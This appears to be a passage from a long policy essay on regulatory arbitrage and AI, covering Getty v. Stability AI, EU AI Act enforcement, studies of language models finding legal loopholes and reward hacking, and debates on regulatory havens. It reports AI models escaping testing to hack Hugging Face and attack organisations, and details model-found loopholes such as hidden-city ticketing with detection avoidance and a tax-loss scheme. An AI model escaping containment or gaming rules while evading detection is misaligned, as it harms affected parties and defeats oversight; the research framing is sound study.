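Getty Images, which licenses photographs, accused Stability AI of training Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, on 12 million images taken from Getty's website without permission. Getty sued in London, where Stability is based. Stability did not deny copying Getty's pictures but said the copying had happened outside the United Kingdom, on computers run by Amazon, according to Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*.

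British copyright law covers only acts in the UK, so the location of the servers could decide the case. Some of Stability's staff worked in Britain, and Getty hoped to show that some of the copying had happened there. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Stability's limited records and complicated training process made it hard to tell what had happened where. Getty also mishandled some of its requests for evidence. Stability's witnesses then testified fairly convincingly that all the training had run on foreign servers, and Getty dropped the claim near the end of the trial in June 2025.

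Getty's other copyright argument was that Stable Diffusion itself was an "infringing copy", which British law forbids anyone to import or deal in. Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) calls this a novel attempt to get around copyright's territorial limits. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), Getty had to show that someone had imported the model into the UK or dealt in it there, that the model was both an "article" and an infringing copy, and that Stability knew or had reason to know it was infringing.

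On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's argument. She found that the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, had never stored Getty's pictures and were more like learned patterns, so there was no infringing copy to import. Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because some of the pictures Stable Diffusion generated carried a version of Getty's watermark. Training abroad was no defence to that claim, which concerned the program's output.

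Smith let Getty appeal because, she said, the meaning of "infringing copy" had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still treated the appeal as undecided on 23 November.

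Even if Getty wins, companies might still have a workaround. People in Britain can download Stable Diffusion or use it through a website. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the weights enter the country only when somebody downloads them, while the website's version runs on servers abroad. A company could stop offering downloads and serve the same customers from overseas.

Training abroad therefore held up as a defence, but the trial court never ruled on whether training in Britain would have been unlawful, because Getty had withdrawn that claim. The case also did not show that Stability had gone abroad to avoid British law; developers rent computers where they are cheap and available. Gringras and Righini (2025), in *Sidley Discusses the UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision*, nevertheless advise that companies training abroad face little legal threat in the UK unless an appeal changes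 the law. These companies can still face legal action where they train, and Getty is also suing Stability in the United States.

### Copyright duties that reach foreign training

The AI Act takes a different approach from the one that failed in London. Article 53(1)(c) requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting owners' opt-outs from text and data mining. According to the preamble, this duty should apply wherever the training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage by using a country with weaker copyright rules. A regulator can ask to see the policy without first proving where the provider copied each picture.

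Yew and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether EU copyright law covers copying done entirely outside the EU. A preamble can help courts interpret a law but isn't binding. A developer might argue that it has a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but that this law doesn't govern its servers in Virginia. Moreover, providers owe this duty to the regulator, so it does not automatically give a photographer a claim for damages.

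In July 2026 the Delhi High Court took a more direct approach to foreign training. It provisionally held that Indian copyright law applied to OpenAI's training abroad because OpenAI had accessed the news agency ANI's material from within India. It also took the preliminary view that the training was probably lawful as fair dealing. According to Mint's *OpenAI Challenges Delhi High Court Ruling On India’s Copyright Law* (2026), OpenAI appealed on 21 November, arguing that merely accessing the material does not infringe copyright, and a hearing is due on 5 December. Britain, the EU and India now each treat foreign training differently, which is the fragmentation that Lancieri describes.

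### When one market's rule spreads

A cross-border rule can also affect people outside the country that made it. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. California was too big a market for carmakers to give up, and other states adopted its limits. The legal scholar Anu Bradford later named the Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide, even where other countries don't require it.

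According to Bradford, this requires a large market, regulators who are capable and willing to set strict rules, and rules that concern something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. It must also be cheaper or easier for the company to follow one standard everywhere than to keep separate versions.

That final condition is uncertain for AI. Suppose following the EU's rules worldwide costs a company €3 million a year more than following them only in Europe. The company will follow them everywhere if a separate European version costs €5 million a year, but only in Europe if it can switch a feature off by location for €1 million. Developers usually test a model's dangerous abilities once for the whole world, so better testing for Europe should benefit everyone. They can easily limit other measures to Europe, such as a label telling users that they are talking to a machine.

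Companies can also withhold a product from the EU. Meta launched its social network Threads there five months after its US launch, and in 2024 it said it would keep its next models that handled images as well as text out of the EU. Those decisions mostly concerned European privacy and competition law, so they mainly suggest how a company might respond to the AI Act. Withholding a product protects Europeans from its faults but denies them its benefits, and it does not improve the version sold elsewhere. A €400,000 compliance bill could keep out a small foreign developer that expects €300,000 of profit from Europe.

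Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to control after release. The EU can fine the developer or order it to withdraw the model, but it can't recall copies that thousands of people have saved. A developer's licence may also forbid Europeans to use the model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that then builds the model into a product for the EU can become responsible for the model provider's duties, though it probably knows less than the developer about how the model was made.

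A developer can avoid the market altogether by using a model only inside its own company. The Act's preamble excludes some purely internal uses from what counts as putting a model on the market. This exclusion is reasonable for a tool that sorts a company's own files, but less reassuring for a powerful model that can reach other people's computers, since that model can affect people outside the company without ever being put on the market.

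### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and order a provider to correct problems. It can also restrict access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

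The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training material nor joined informal talks with the office. These covered how each company complied with EU copyright law, and may begin to test how far that duty applies to training outside the EU.

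The limits of the research and internal-use exclusions began to matter in practice that summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during testing. In October the Commission asked both companies for information about the incidents. Some lawyers thought the Act didn't apply because the models were still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

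That interpretation would close part of the gap, but only after something had gone wrong. A company would find it hard to know beforehand whether the rules applied to a test, because the answer would depend on whether the test failed. The companies could also dispute the interpretation in court. People familiar with the matter gave Bloomberg another basis for a case, saying the escapes might amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research.

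The Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. A January start would come about six months after OpenAI's disclosure. The case could worsen relations with the United States, where President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

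One newer rule leaves less to the provider's judgement because it bans a product outright. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems that companies sell, put into service or use in the EU, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the day the ban began, the Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The makers of these apps may be small and hard to find, but regulators can still restrict foreign developers' access to Europeans through app stores.

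National authorities will do most of the enforcing once the high-risk duties start. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission which office would serve as their single point of contact. The postponement of the high-risk duties gives the others time to catch up.

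## Experiments on AI systems that find loopholes

Yew and colleagues found possible ways around the EU AI Act by reading it closely. In the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security researcher Bruce Schneier suggested that AI could automate this kind of search. He defined a hack as something a system's rules allow but its designers neither intended nor foresaw, which includes tax loopholes as well as software flaws.

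Schneier thought that AI might find in days or even seconds loopholes that take people months or years to find, and that governments could not cope with hundreds of new ones at once. He expected ambiguity to protect most laws for a while, because a computer needed rules in a form it could calculate with. That protection is weaker now that language models can work from the ordinary text of a law. He worried most about AI that finds loopholes unprompted, since people might never learn that it had done so.

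### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking happens when the system raises its score in a way its designers did not intend. Schneier describes a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture, and rewarded it for not triggering its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back.

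A better scoring rule helps only so much. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the problem to writing contracts, which never cover every situation. Laws have similar gaps because they often use something easy to measure, such as the number of months a turbine stays on a site, to serve a purpose that is harder to measure. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, a June 2026 paper by Wei Liu and colleagues, tested whether a model trained only to score well under a set of rules would start to use loopholes in those rules.

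### Seventy-two simulated rule systems

The researchers built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 on real rules, including American rules on insider trading and bankruptcy, and removed the fixes that authorities later made. For another 20, a language model invented rules with a planted loophole, and people checked them. The last 20 move those invented rules to fictional worlds, such as a magical academy, so that a model can't rely on what it has read about real institutions.

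In each system, the model reads the rules, its role and a list of what earns or loses points. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. It writes six plans in ordinary language, and a second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, works out what actions each plan involves, what they lead to and how many points they earn. The first model never sees the list of possible actions or their effects. Training then makes the first model more likely to write plans like the best ones. When a plan succeeds through a loophole, the software adds a rule against that loophole, and later plans that break the new rule earn nothing. After ten rounds, the model has written 60 plans.

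The main model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which anyone can download. On the 32 historical systems, it found 61.25% of the loopholes that authorities had later closed (its recall), and 90.85% of its strategies matched a real fix (its precision). Liu and colleagues compared these results with three ways of getting 60 plans from the same model without training it.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
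| Write all 60 plans at once, with no feedback | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Write plans in rounds, with a growing list of closed loopholes | 42.81% | 79.32% |
| Combine and alter the best plans so far | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% |

The untrained model found more than half of the loopholes by writing 60 plans, so most of the ability was there before training. Training added only 7.5 percentage points over the best of the other methods.

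Four other downloadable models found 46–52% of the historical loopholes after the same training. All five models are small by 2026 standards. The researchers didn't test the strongest commercial models, which might well find more.

The usual safeguards did little to stop this. The model often refused when the researchers told it outright to "hack this system", but hardly ever when they asked only for a high score. When they asked it to review the loophole strategies it had found, it flagged 37% of them as exploitative.

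### The airline ticket

One of the historical systems covers airline tickets. The traveller earns a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving, and the airline can suspend the frequent-flyer accounts of people who break its conditions. Airlines sometimes charge more for a direct flight to a city than for a longer journey that connects there. If a direct flight to Chicago costs $300 and a ticket to Denver with a change in Chicago costs $180, a traveller going to Chicago can buy the Denver ticket and leave the airport in Chicago. This trick, called hidden-city ticketing, would earn 120 points for the saving and 50 for arriving.

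The trained model's plan combined hidden-city tickets with some precautions. Travellers would take only hand luggage, since the airline would send a checked bag on to Denver, and would avoid linking a frequent-flyer account to the booking, because that would help the airline spot the skipped flight. The plan also included comparing fuel surcharges and booking seven to sixteen weeks ahead in a browser's private mode. Gemini, which was also used to judge the matches, matched this one plan to loopholes that nine of the ten later fixes addressed.

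The score of nine out of ten overstates the result. Travellers have used hidden-city tickets for decades and share the same tips online, so the model had probably read them. Several of the fixes concern return tickets, one-way fares or visa checks, which the plan never mentions, so the judge seems to have been generous. Still, the model produced a usable plan, including ways to avoid detection, without being asked for a loophole.

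### Penalties and patches

Liu and colleagues also varied the penalties from zero to 20 times their original size. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but even at 20 times the model still found most of the historical loopholes. This makes sense if a good loophole avoids the penalty. If an airline doesn't notice that a passenger skipped a flight, it takes away none of their miles, however many its rules allow. Similarly, a higher fine deters a company that plans to break a rule and pay, but not one that has found a lawful way around the rule.

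Stating the penalty for breaking a rule may weaken the rule. In the tests in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a stated penalty led some models to weigh the penalty against the benefit of breaking a ban. The paper compares this with the finding by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini that parents collected their children late more often after day-care centres introduced a fine. Other models treated a rule in their instructions as a firm limit, but every model broke rules in at least one realistic situation.

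SocioHack ran five of the historical systems for 100 rounds instead of ten to test whether the loopholes would eventually run out as they were closed. The model kept finding more, including 65 in the airline system and 64 in one about drug patents. Many of the new rules addressed a strategy's wording or visible result but not its mechanism, so later plans did much the same thing in more compliant language.

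The new rules had some effect. In four of the five systems, the best score came early and later plans earned less, so replacement loopholes seem to be worth less than the ones they replace. By the last round, about one in six airline plans passed the checks, and none did in the other four systems. These pass rates are rough because each round had only a handful of plans.

### What the models already knew

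All of this happened in a simulation. No airline or government agency dealt with any of the plans, so the experiment can't show how many would work in practice or how soon someone would stop them.

The AI judge was reasonably accurate, matching the human verdict on 93 of 100 sample pairs of strategies and fixes. The two human reviewers had agreed with each other on only 83, and a third settled the rest. The researchers also checked whether the model had merely learned which plans Gemini scores highly. Shown pairs of plans, the model picked the higher-scoring one 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. This is only mildly reassuring, because training can reinforce a habit that raises the score even if the model can't predict the score.

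A bigger problem is that the models' training data probably included descriptions of the historical loopholes. In the system based on American drug-patent law, the model first found a loophole that Congress had closed in 2003, then one that the Supreme Court had restricted in 2013, and then some that Congress has discussed but not closed. Liu and colleagues see this as the model retracing the history of reform, but it may instead have started with the loopholes that people write about most.

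The invented rules partly answer this doubt, since no model can have read about the regulations of a newly invented magical academy. The trained model found about 52% of the planted loopholes in both invented sets. But the untrained model found 60.6% in the fictional set when it wrote all its plans at once, and combining plans did slightly better than training in the other set. Models can evidently find loopholes they haven't read about, but training helped mainly on the historical rules, where memory could help most.

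However, a model trained on the historical rules scored over 15 points higher on the invented rules than a model trained on those directly, so it may have learned something general about loopholes. That figure is for the best of several saved versions of the model, so it somewhat overstates the model's performance.

### Asking a model for a loophole

Other researchers have given models a motive to use loopholes or directly asked for loopholes. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible, such as gold rings, but to comply when a user asked for "some". Meta's Llama-3.1-70B gave the user one object in 318 of 480 trials, although when asked separately, it correctly said that the user wanted more than one. It gave no more when it had 10,000 objects or when the objects were cheap. Several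 other models usually gave more.

Choi and colleagues also used a made-up tax rule for people who live in Texas and are married or have given to charity. Without a comma, a reader can group those conditions in two ways. Some models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to choose whichever grouping gave their client the lower tax.

Real tax law is much harder. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) collected 36 known American tax strategies, mostly from a public list kept by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Each took an expert at least nine hours to write out and check, and many such experts charge more than $1,000 an hour. The researchers gave two models the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a strategy. An expert judged that 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, and 7 of the 36 from Claude 3.5.

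One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, in which several people invest together, and a pair of opposite bets, where one gains whatever the other loses. Suppose one bet gains $100, the other loses $100, and the taxpayer owns 90% of the fund. The fund first sells the losing bet, which gives the taxpayer $90 of tax losses. The other investors then put in more money until the taxpayer owns only 10%. When the fund sells the winning bet, the taxpayer gets $10 of the taxable gain. The taxpayer can deduct a net $80, although the two bets together have lost nothing. Because both sales fall in the same tax year, the strategy avoids a law against using such pairs to create losses.

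The researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier description of the strategy. They also doubt the models had memorised the known strategies, because the public sources leave out details and newer models could fill in a missing step only about half the time.

The models were poor at checking strategies like the ones they generate. The researchers changed one step in each known strategy so that it could no longer succeed, then asked newer models whether it was at least legally arguable. OpenAI's o3 rated 12 of the 36 as arguable and Claude 4 rated 20, where an expert would have rated none. A company that used these models would do less searching itself but would still need an expert to pick out the strategies that work, roughly one in three of o1-preview's. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones would probably be better at both finding and checking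 strategies.

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, got around the checking problem by turning a small set of tax and company laws into computer code. Their program generated many ways for one multinational to arrange its subsidiaries and patent licences in four countries and Bermuda. The arrangements it compared all had the same sales, so their profits after tax would be nearly equal if tax law treated them alike. Some were far more profitable than the rest.

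The most profitable group relied on two Dutch provisions about dealings with low-tax places such as Bermuda. This was the Dutch half of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that multinationals used from about 2000 to 2020. The program derived the scheme from the rules, but people chose which rules to give it, and turning a whole tax code into software would be a huge job.

### What AI can and cannot speed up

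None of these experiments shows a company using AI to get around an approval. Schneier wrote in 2021 that AI was already looking for loopholes in contracts, but his source was a 2018 magazine article about law firms. He also described DoNotPay, a service that automates challenges to parking tickets and had helped overturn hundreds of thousands of them. Software can evidently file standard legal claims on a large scale, but that is different from finding a new way around a law. As Blair-Stanek and colleagues point out, tax advisers guard their plans closely, so companies could be using AI to search for loopholes without the public knowing.

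AI is most useful for workarounds that consist of reading and writing. It can compare the rules of fifty states, draft contracts for a new subsidiary and fill in the forms. A bank's conduit was largely a set of contracts, so a bank using today's models could probably design one faster, but investors would still have to trust the conduit.

xAI's turbines needed much more than paperwork. A model could have drafted the company's request to Mississippi in minutes, but it couldn't have hauled the turbines to Southaven and connected them to a gas pipeline. Nor can a model make a government welcoming. Uber moved its self-driving cars to Arizona within days because the governor wanted them there.

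AI can draft a motion overnight, but it can't make a judge rule faster, as the NAACP's long wait for a ruling on xAI's turbines suggests. If AI makes it cheap to file more motions and appeals, a company that is already operating could lengthen the closing lag without finding a new loophole.

Companies applying for approval can use the same tools. A drug company could finish its documents sooner and would have less reason to go abroad, although its animal tests would take just as long.

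### One route after another

Suppose the applicant in the invented one-route example starts setting up a second route as soon as the authorities close the first. The approval again takes D = 24 months, and the authorities need C = 18 months to close each route.

If a route takes R = 3 months to set up, the first one runs from month 3 to month 21. The second is ready in month 24, when the approval arrives anyway, so it adds nothing. If AI cuts the set-up time to 1 month, the first route runs from month 1 to month 19 and the second from month 20 to month 24. The second route then adds

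D − C − 2R = 24 − 18 − 2 = 4 months,

and total unapproved operation rises from 18 months to 22.

At 1 million a month, the four extra months from the second route bring in 4 million. Setting it up with AI's help costs half a million, so the route is profitable unless new fines and lost customers cost more than 3.5 million. If the applicant again faced the expected penalty of 5 million from the one-route example, it would stop after the first route. A smaller penalty would deter the applicant if replacement routes are less profitable, as replacement loopholes were in most of the long SocioHack runs.

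Closing routes sooner also helps the authorities less when applicants can quickly find new ones. The table shows the effect of closing each route in 6 months instead of 18, assuming the applicant can always find another and thinks it worth the cost.

| Set-up time for each route | Time to close each route | Routes used | Months of unapproved operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 18 months | 1 | 18 |
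| 1 month | 18 months | 2 | 22 |
| 3 months | 6 months | 3 | 15 |
| 1 month | 6 months | 4 | 20 |

An applicant with only one route would operate for 6 months before the authorities closed it. An applicant with four routes that can replace a closed one in a month would operate for 20 months, almost as long as when the authorities took three times as long to act. Against such an applicant, an anti-avoidance clause that covers many routes at once is much more useful than a series of narrow fixes. But few applicants will have four routes, and AI can't shorten the set-up much when each route requires moving heavy equipment.

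### Testing rules before they take effect

Regulators could run the same search on a draft bill by giving a model the text, rewarding it for paying less tax or starting work sooner, and seeing which loopholes it uses. Changing a draft is usually much easier than changing a law that companies have built a business on. Liu and colleagues suggest this use because their model found over half of the historical gaps, many of which authorities had fixed only after people exploited them. They add that experts must check whatever the model proposes.

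Tax officials could use Fratrič and colleagues' method to look for arrangements with the same sales but very different profits after tax. Blair-Stanek and colleagues have shared all 36 of their strategies with IRS researchers but published only five, partly to avoid helping people who want to reduce their taxes.

Machine-readable rules would be easier to test, but companies could also search them for loopholes with less effort. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* simulates firms and uses an index to measure how much of their conduct is close to the legal limit. The index was 0.367 under vague rules and 0.411 under machine-readable ones. Regular updates to the rules slightly reduced the harm to consumers but did not reliably stop firms from seeking the limit. A design meant to prevent gaming lowered the index to about 0.38 and reduced harm more, with the same enforcement budget.

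Lawmakers can ignore the loopholes that a test reveals. American regulators, for example, knew how banks used conduits and allowed most of it. Schneier expected public testing to help, because journalists and campaigners could also run a bill through a model and publish the loopholes before the vote. He thought defenders would eventually benefit most, but that the transition would be dangerous because so many untested laws are already in force.

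Agencies can sometimes close a gap in an existing law quickly. In December 2017, Congress limited the deduction for property taxes starting in 2018, and some homeowners tried to pay their 2018 bills early. Before the year ended, the IRS explained that this would not work in most cases. A ruling was enough because the question was how to interpret the law. If the wording had clearly allowed early payment, Congress would have had to amend the law, and lawmakers could have found the loophole before the vote by testing the bill.

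## When slow approvals still give time to correct harm

The IRS dealt with early property-tax payments before the end of the year, but few of the approval workarounds in the earlier cases were closed that quickly. In the table below, "time gained" is how much sooner the activity started, or how long it ran, without the required permission. Banks faced no waiting period, so their row gives the share of the capital charge they avoided.

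| Case | Rule avoided | Route | Time gained | Closing lag | What closed the route | Could the harm be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank conduits, United States | Capital charge | Restructuring | No wait; 90–100% of the charge avoided | 5½ years from July 2004 | A rule by four federal agencies, after the run | No, the banks had already taken the losses |
| First drug trials in China | FDA permission to test | Relocation | About 7 months (industry figure) | Still open | Nothing, though the FDA still controls sales | Not for injured trial subjects; American buyers are not yet exposed |
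| Ride-hailing, California | Carrier permits | Reclassification and entry before permission | Over 3 years | Never closed | The state legalised the service | Partly: the insurance gap, but not the traffic |
| UberPop, Denmark | Taxi licences | Entry before permission | 2 years 5 months | 2 years 5 months | Fines on drivers and a new taxi law | Mostly, because the service stopped |
| Uber's self-driving cars, San Francisco | Testing permit | Reclassification | 7 days | 7 days | The state cancelled the cars' registrations | Yes, nobody was injured |
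| The same cars, Arizona | California's testing permit | Relocation | About 3 months, until Uber had a California permit | 15 months | The governor's order, after a death | No |
| xAI's turbines, Mississippi | Air permit | Reclassification | At least 6½ months | 13 months by the end of November 2026, still open | Nothing yet; a lawsuit is pending | The turbines can stop, but neighbours have already breathed the exhaust |
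| EU AI Act | Duties on providers | Mostly hypothetical | Unknown | Unknown | Courts have yet to rule | Partly: regulators can't recall downloaded models |

The table probably makes approvals look weaker than they are. A company that applies, waits and opens on schedule gets no press coverage, so most well-documented cases involve someone getting around the approval process.

The regulator with the shortest lag, seven days, could act without first winning a legal argument. In most cases with long lags, the authorities knew what was happening and allowed it, or had to wait for a court or a parliament.

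### Five explanations and their exceptions

The FDA's control over drug sales is the rule that held best. Of the usual explanations for why some rules hold, the best is probably that they are tied to market access, but this doesn't work when customers travel, as patients do to Próspera. Someone with a fatal disease might make that trip, though few people would for a headache pill.

Some activities can't easily move. A taxi ride across San Francisco has to take place there, so Uber couldn't avoid Californian officials by moving those rides elsewhere. Uber lost in Denmark but won in California, where being tied to the place may have helped it. The riders who would have lost the service lived and voted in the same state as the officials who wanted to stop it, whereas a drug trial in Shanghai has no such supporters in Washington.

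Lawyers often recommend defining a business by what it does rather than what it calls itself. The EU's Court of Justice classified UberPop that way, and American regulators did much the same when they ended the conduits' exemption. California's commissioners did too, but then wrote lighter rules for Uber. A functional definition settles which category a business belongs in, but someone still has to decide how strict the rules for that category should be.

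Companies also lobby over how legislators word the definition. Yew and colleagues note that Workday, whose software helps employers recruit, has proposed AI policies covering only systems that are a "controlling" factor in a "consequential decision". That is a functional test, but Workday could argue that it excludes a program that only gathers signals for a human recruiter.

Private enforcement worked for Germany's taxi businesses. In Mississippi, the NAACP's suit is still active, but xAI kept adding turbines while the court considered it. The right to sue protects the neighbours much less unless a court quickly orders the company to stop.

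A rule might also hold because no other place gains from being lax. Arizona and Mississippi fit this explanation, since Arizona welcomed Uber's cars and Mississippi had a $20 billion investment to consider. Drug trials don't fit, because the FDA's control over American sales has held even though Australia evidently wants the business and pays companies a tax rebate to run research there. The conduits are an exception in the other direction, because American agencies relaxed the rule for banks at home, so nobody had to go elsewhere.

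Eight rows are too few to separate five explanations that overlap this much. Most of the rows fit a slightly different explanation, that a rule held when an authority could withhold something the company still needed, such as a sales approval or a registration, and was willing to do so. This explanation is based on the same cases it explains, so it needs testing on others. It also doesn't explain why some officials were willing and others weren't.

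### Whether AI will wait for the rules

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that "slow diffusion will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks", where diffusion means a technology's spread through society. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still rely on decades-old statistical methods.

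One reason is that newer methods are harder to check. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

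Arbitrage would not remove this kind of slowness. A hospital in the most permissive country would get the same false alarms from the sepsis tool and have the same reason to distrust it. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that regulation often enforces these limits, citing the FDA and the EU AI Act. The record on drug sales supports the FDA example. The AI Act is weaker support because its duties for high-risk systems haven't begun and will rely mostly on self-assessment.

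Self-driving cars, another of their examples, fit the first half of the account better than the second. Safety concerns stretched development over two decades, but once Tesla judged its system ready, it chose a state with light rules and expanded quickly there.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagines AI systems that are smarter than Nobel prizewinners in most fields and run in millions of copies. He expects slow experiments, missing data and human laws to limit them at first. Over time, he writes, "intelligence itself increasingly routes around the other factors", even if those never disappear. One example he gives, provided it is done ethically, is "helping to create new jurisdictions where clinical trials have less bureaucracy".

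Places like that already exist without AI's help. In the table, they save perhaps seven months on a first trial, but companies still need FDA approval to sell in the US. An AI system might help a government draft a law on clinical trials in an afternoon, but the law would do little for a company with American customers unless the FDA accepted the trial results.

Amodei also predicts that clinical trials could take a single year. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* objects that he seems to confuse the chance that a drug works with the time it takes to find out. Better drug design may raise the chance of success, but a company still has to recruit 1,000 patients at ten sites and ship temperature-sensitive vials to them. This seems right, though patients enrol faster in China, so a company can shorten recruitment by moving its trial there.

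*The Great Inflection?* (Clancy and Besiroglu, 2023) is a debate about whether AI that can do most human work would make the world economy grow, for a decade or more, at least ten times as fast as it did over the previous century. Matt Clancy, an economist, put the chance at 10–20%. He expected "a billion little bottlenecks", including planning permission, drug approvals and professional licences, none of which would be enough on its own to prevent such growth.

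Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, put it at 65%. He accepted that regulation might slow AI down but thought the gains would create "powerful incentives for eliminating or bypassing any existing constraints". Clancy replied that those incentives depend on AI already being as powerful as Besiroglu expects, and that other bottlenecks might keep AI from becoming that powerful.

Clancy and Besiroglu could both be right about approvals. Suppose a product takes eight years to develop and test and another two to get through approval, and AI cuts the eight years to two. The whole project then takes four years instead of ten. Skipping approval would have brought the product out 20% sooner before AI, but would now bring it out 50% sooner. Approval has become a serious bottleneck, as Clancy would expect, and is also much more tempting to avoid, as Besiroglu would expect.

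### The argument that one permissive country is enough

If most countries restrict a technology, a single country that allows it may be enough to undermine the restrictions. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, argued in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* that "enormous industrial output can be created relatively quickly" in a place that decides to become a "regulatory haven". He is describing an economy in which AI systems and robots build more AI systems and robots. In his example, if the United States forbade the construction this needs, the United Arab Emirates could allow it and multiply its income a hundredfold. He expects stricter countries to change their rules when they see such growth.

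Nuclear power is the obvious comparison, because strict rules did hold it back in much of the world. Shulman answers that France could build as many reactors as it liked but couldn't ship cheap electricity to everyone else, so a few permissive countries captured only a small part of the benefit. Also, no country became militarily helpless because it had too few civilian reactors.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reach a similar conclusion in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They think regulation is "unlikely" to block explosive growth, and expect it to work about as well as nuclear arms control, where governments coordinate but haven't stopped proliferation. They cite England, which banned the export of key machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. People smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, and the government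 eventually repealed the bans as futile.

Erdil and Besiroglu concede that the largest training runs need so much computing hardware that governments could police them for some time. They think enforcement will get harder as software improves. One of the estimates they cite is that the computation needed for a given result halves every nine months, though this figure is very uncertain.

Their claim is about whether regulation can hold growth near its historical rate for several decades. Correcting harm requires a much shorter delay. They accept that regulation may delay AI's economic effects, and a two-year delay could be long enough to find a dangerous fault even if it didn't change the growth rate of the 2050s. So someone can agree with nearly everything they say and still think approvals are worth having.

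Nothing in the table resembles a hundredfold rise in income, so the cases can't refute Shulman, but they do suggest that a haven would need to produce things people elsewhere can use. Arizona could host Uber's tests, but a ride in Phoenix is no use to a passenger in San Francisco. Data from a trial in Melbourne can support an approval in the United States, but only if the FDA accepts it. Stable Diffusion is the closest to what Shulman describes, since Stability trained it on foreign servers and people in Britain could use it over the internet. Even so, a haven that relies on exports depends on its customers' governments, which could apply market access rules to whatever it sells.

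A haven would also depend on imports. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the most powerful AI chips, and a government that controls such a supply can withhold it, as California withheld Uber's registrations. Nobody knows how long that would restrain a country that had already stocked up and started growing. Shulman also expects a haven to expand into the oceans and space, where a customer's import rules would matter less.

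In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson concluded that the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output, "but only if it was trying hard to do so". This offers only limited support for the idea that a small permissive state could force other countries to follow it, because the leader in AI need not be the country with the loosest rules.

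AI companies have made a nearer-term version of the argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to countries with minimal oversight. The paper disputes this and calls the "wild west" of Chinese AI largely a myth. OpenAI would gain from lighter rules, so its warning deserves some suspicion, though it could still be right. The cases partly support it, since companies did move drug trials and test cars to places with lighter rules, but they kept seeking customers in the places they had left. An AI developer that wanted to escape American or European rules on sales would have to give up its customers there, which would cost far more than renting servers in another country.

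### What permissive places can teach strict ones

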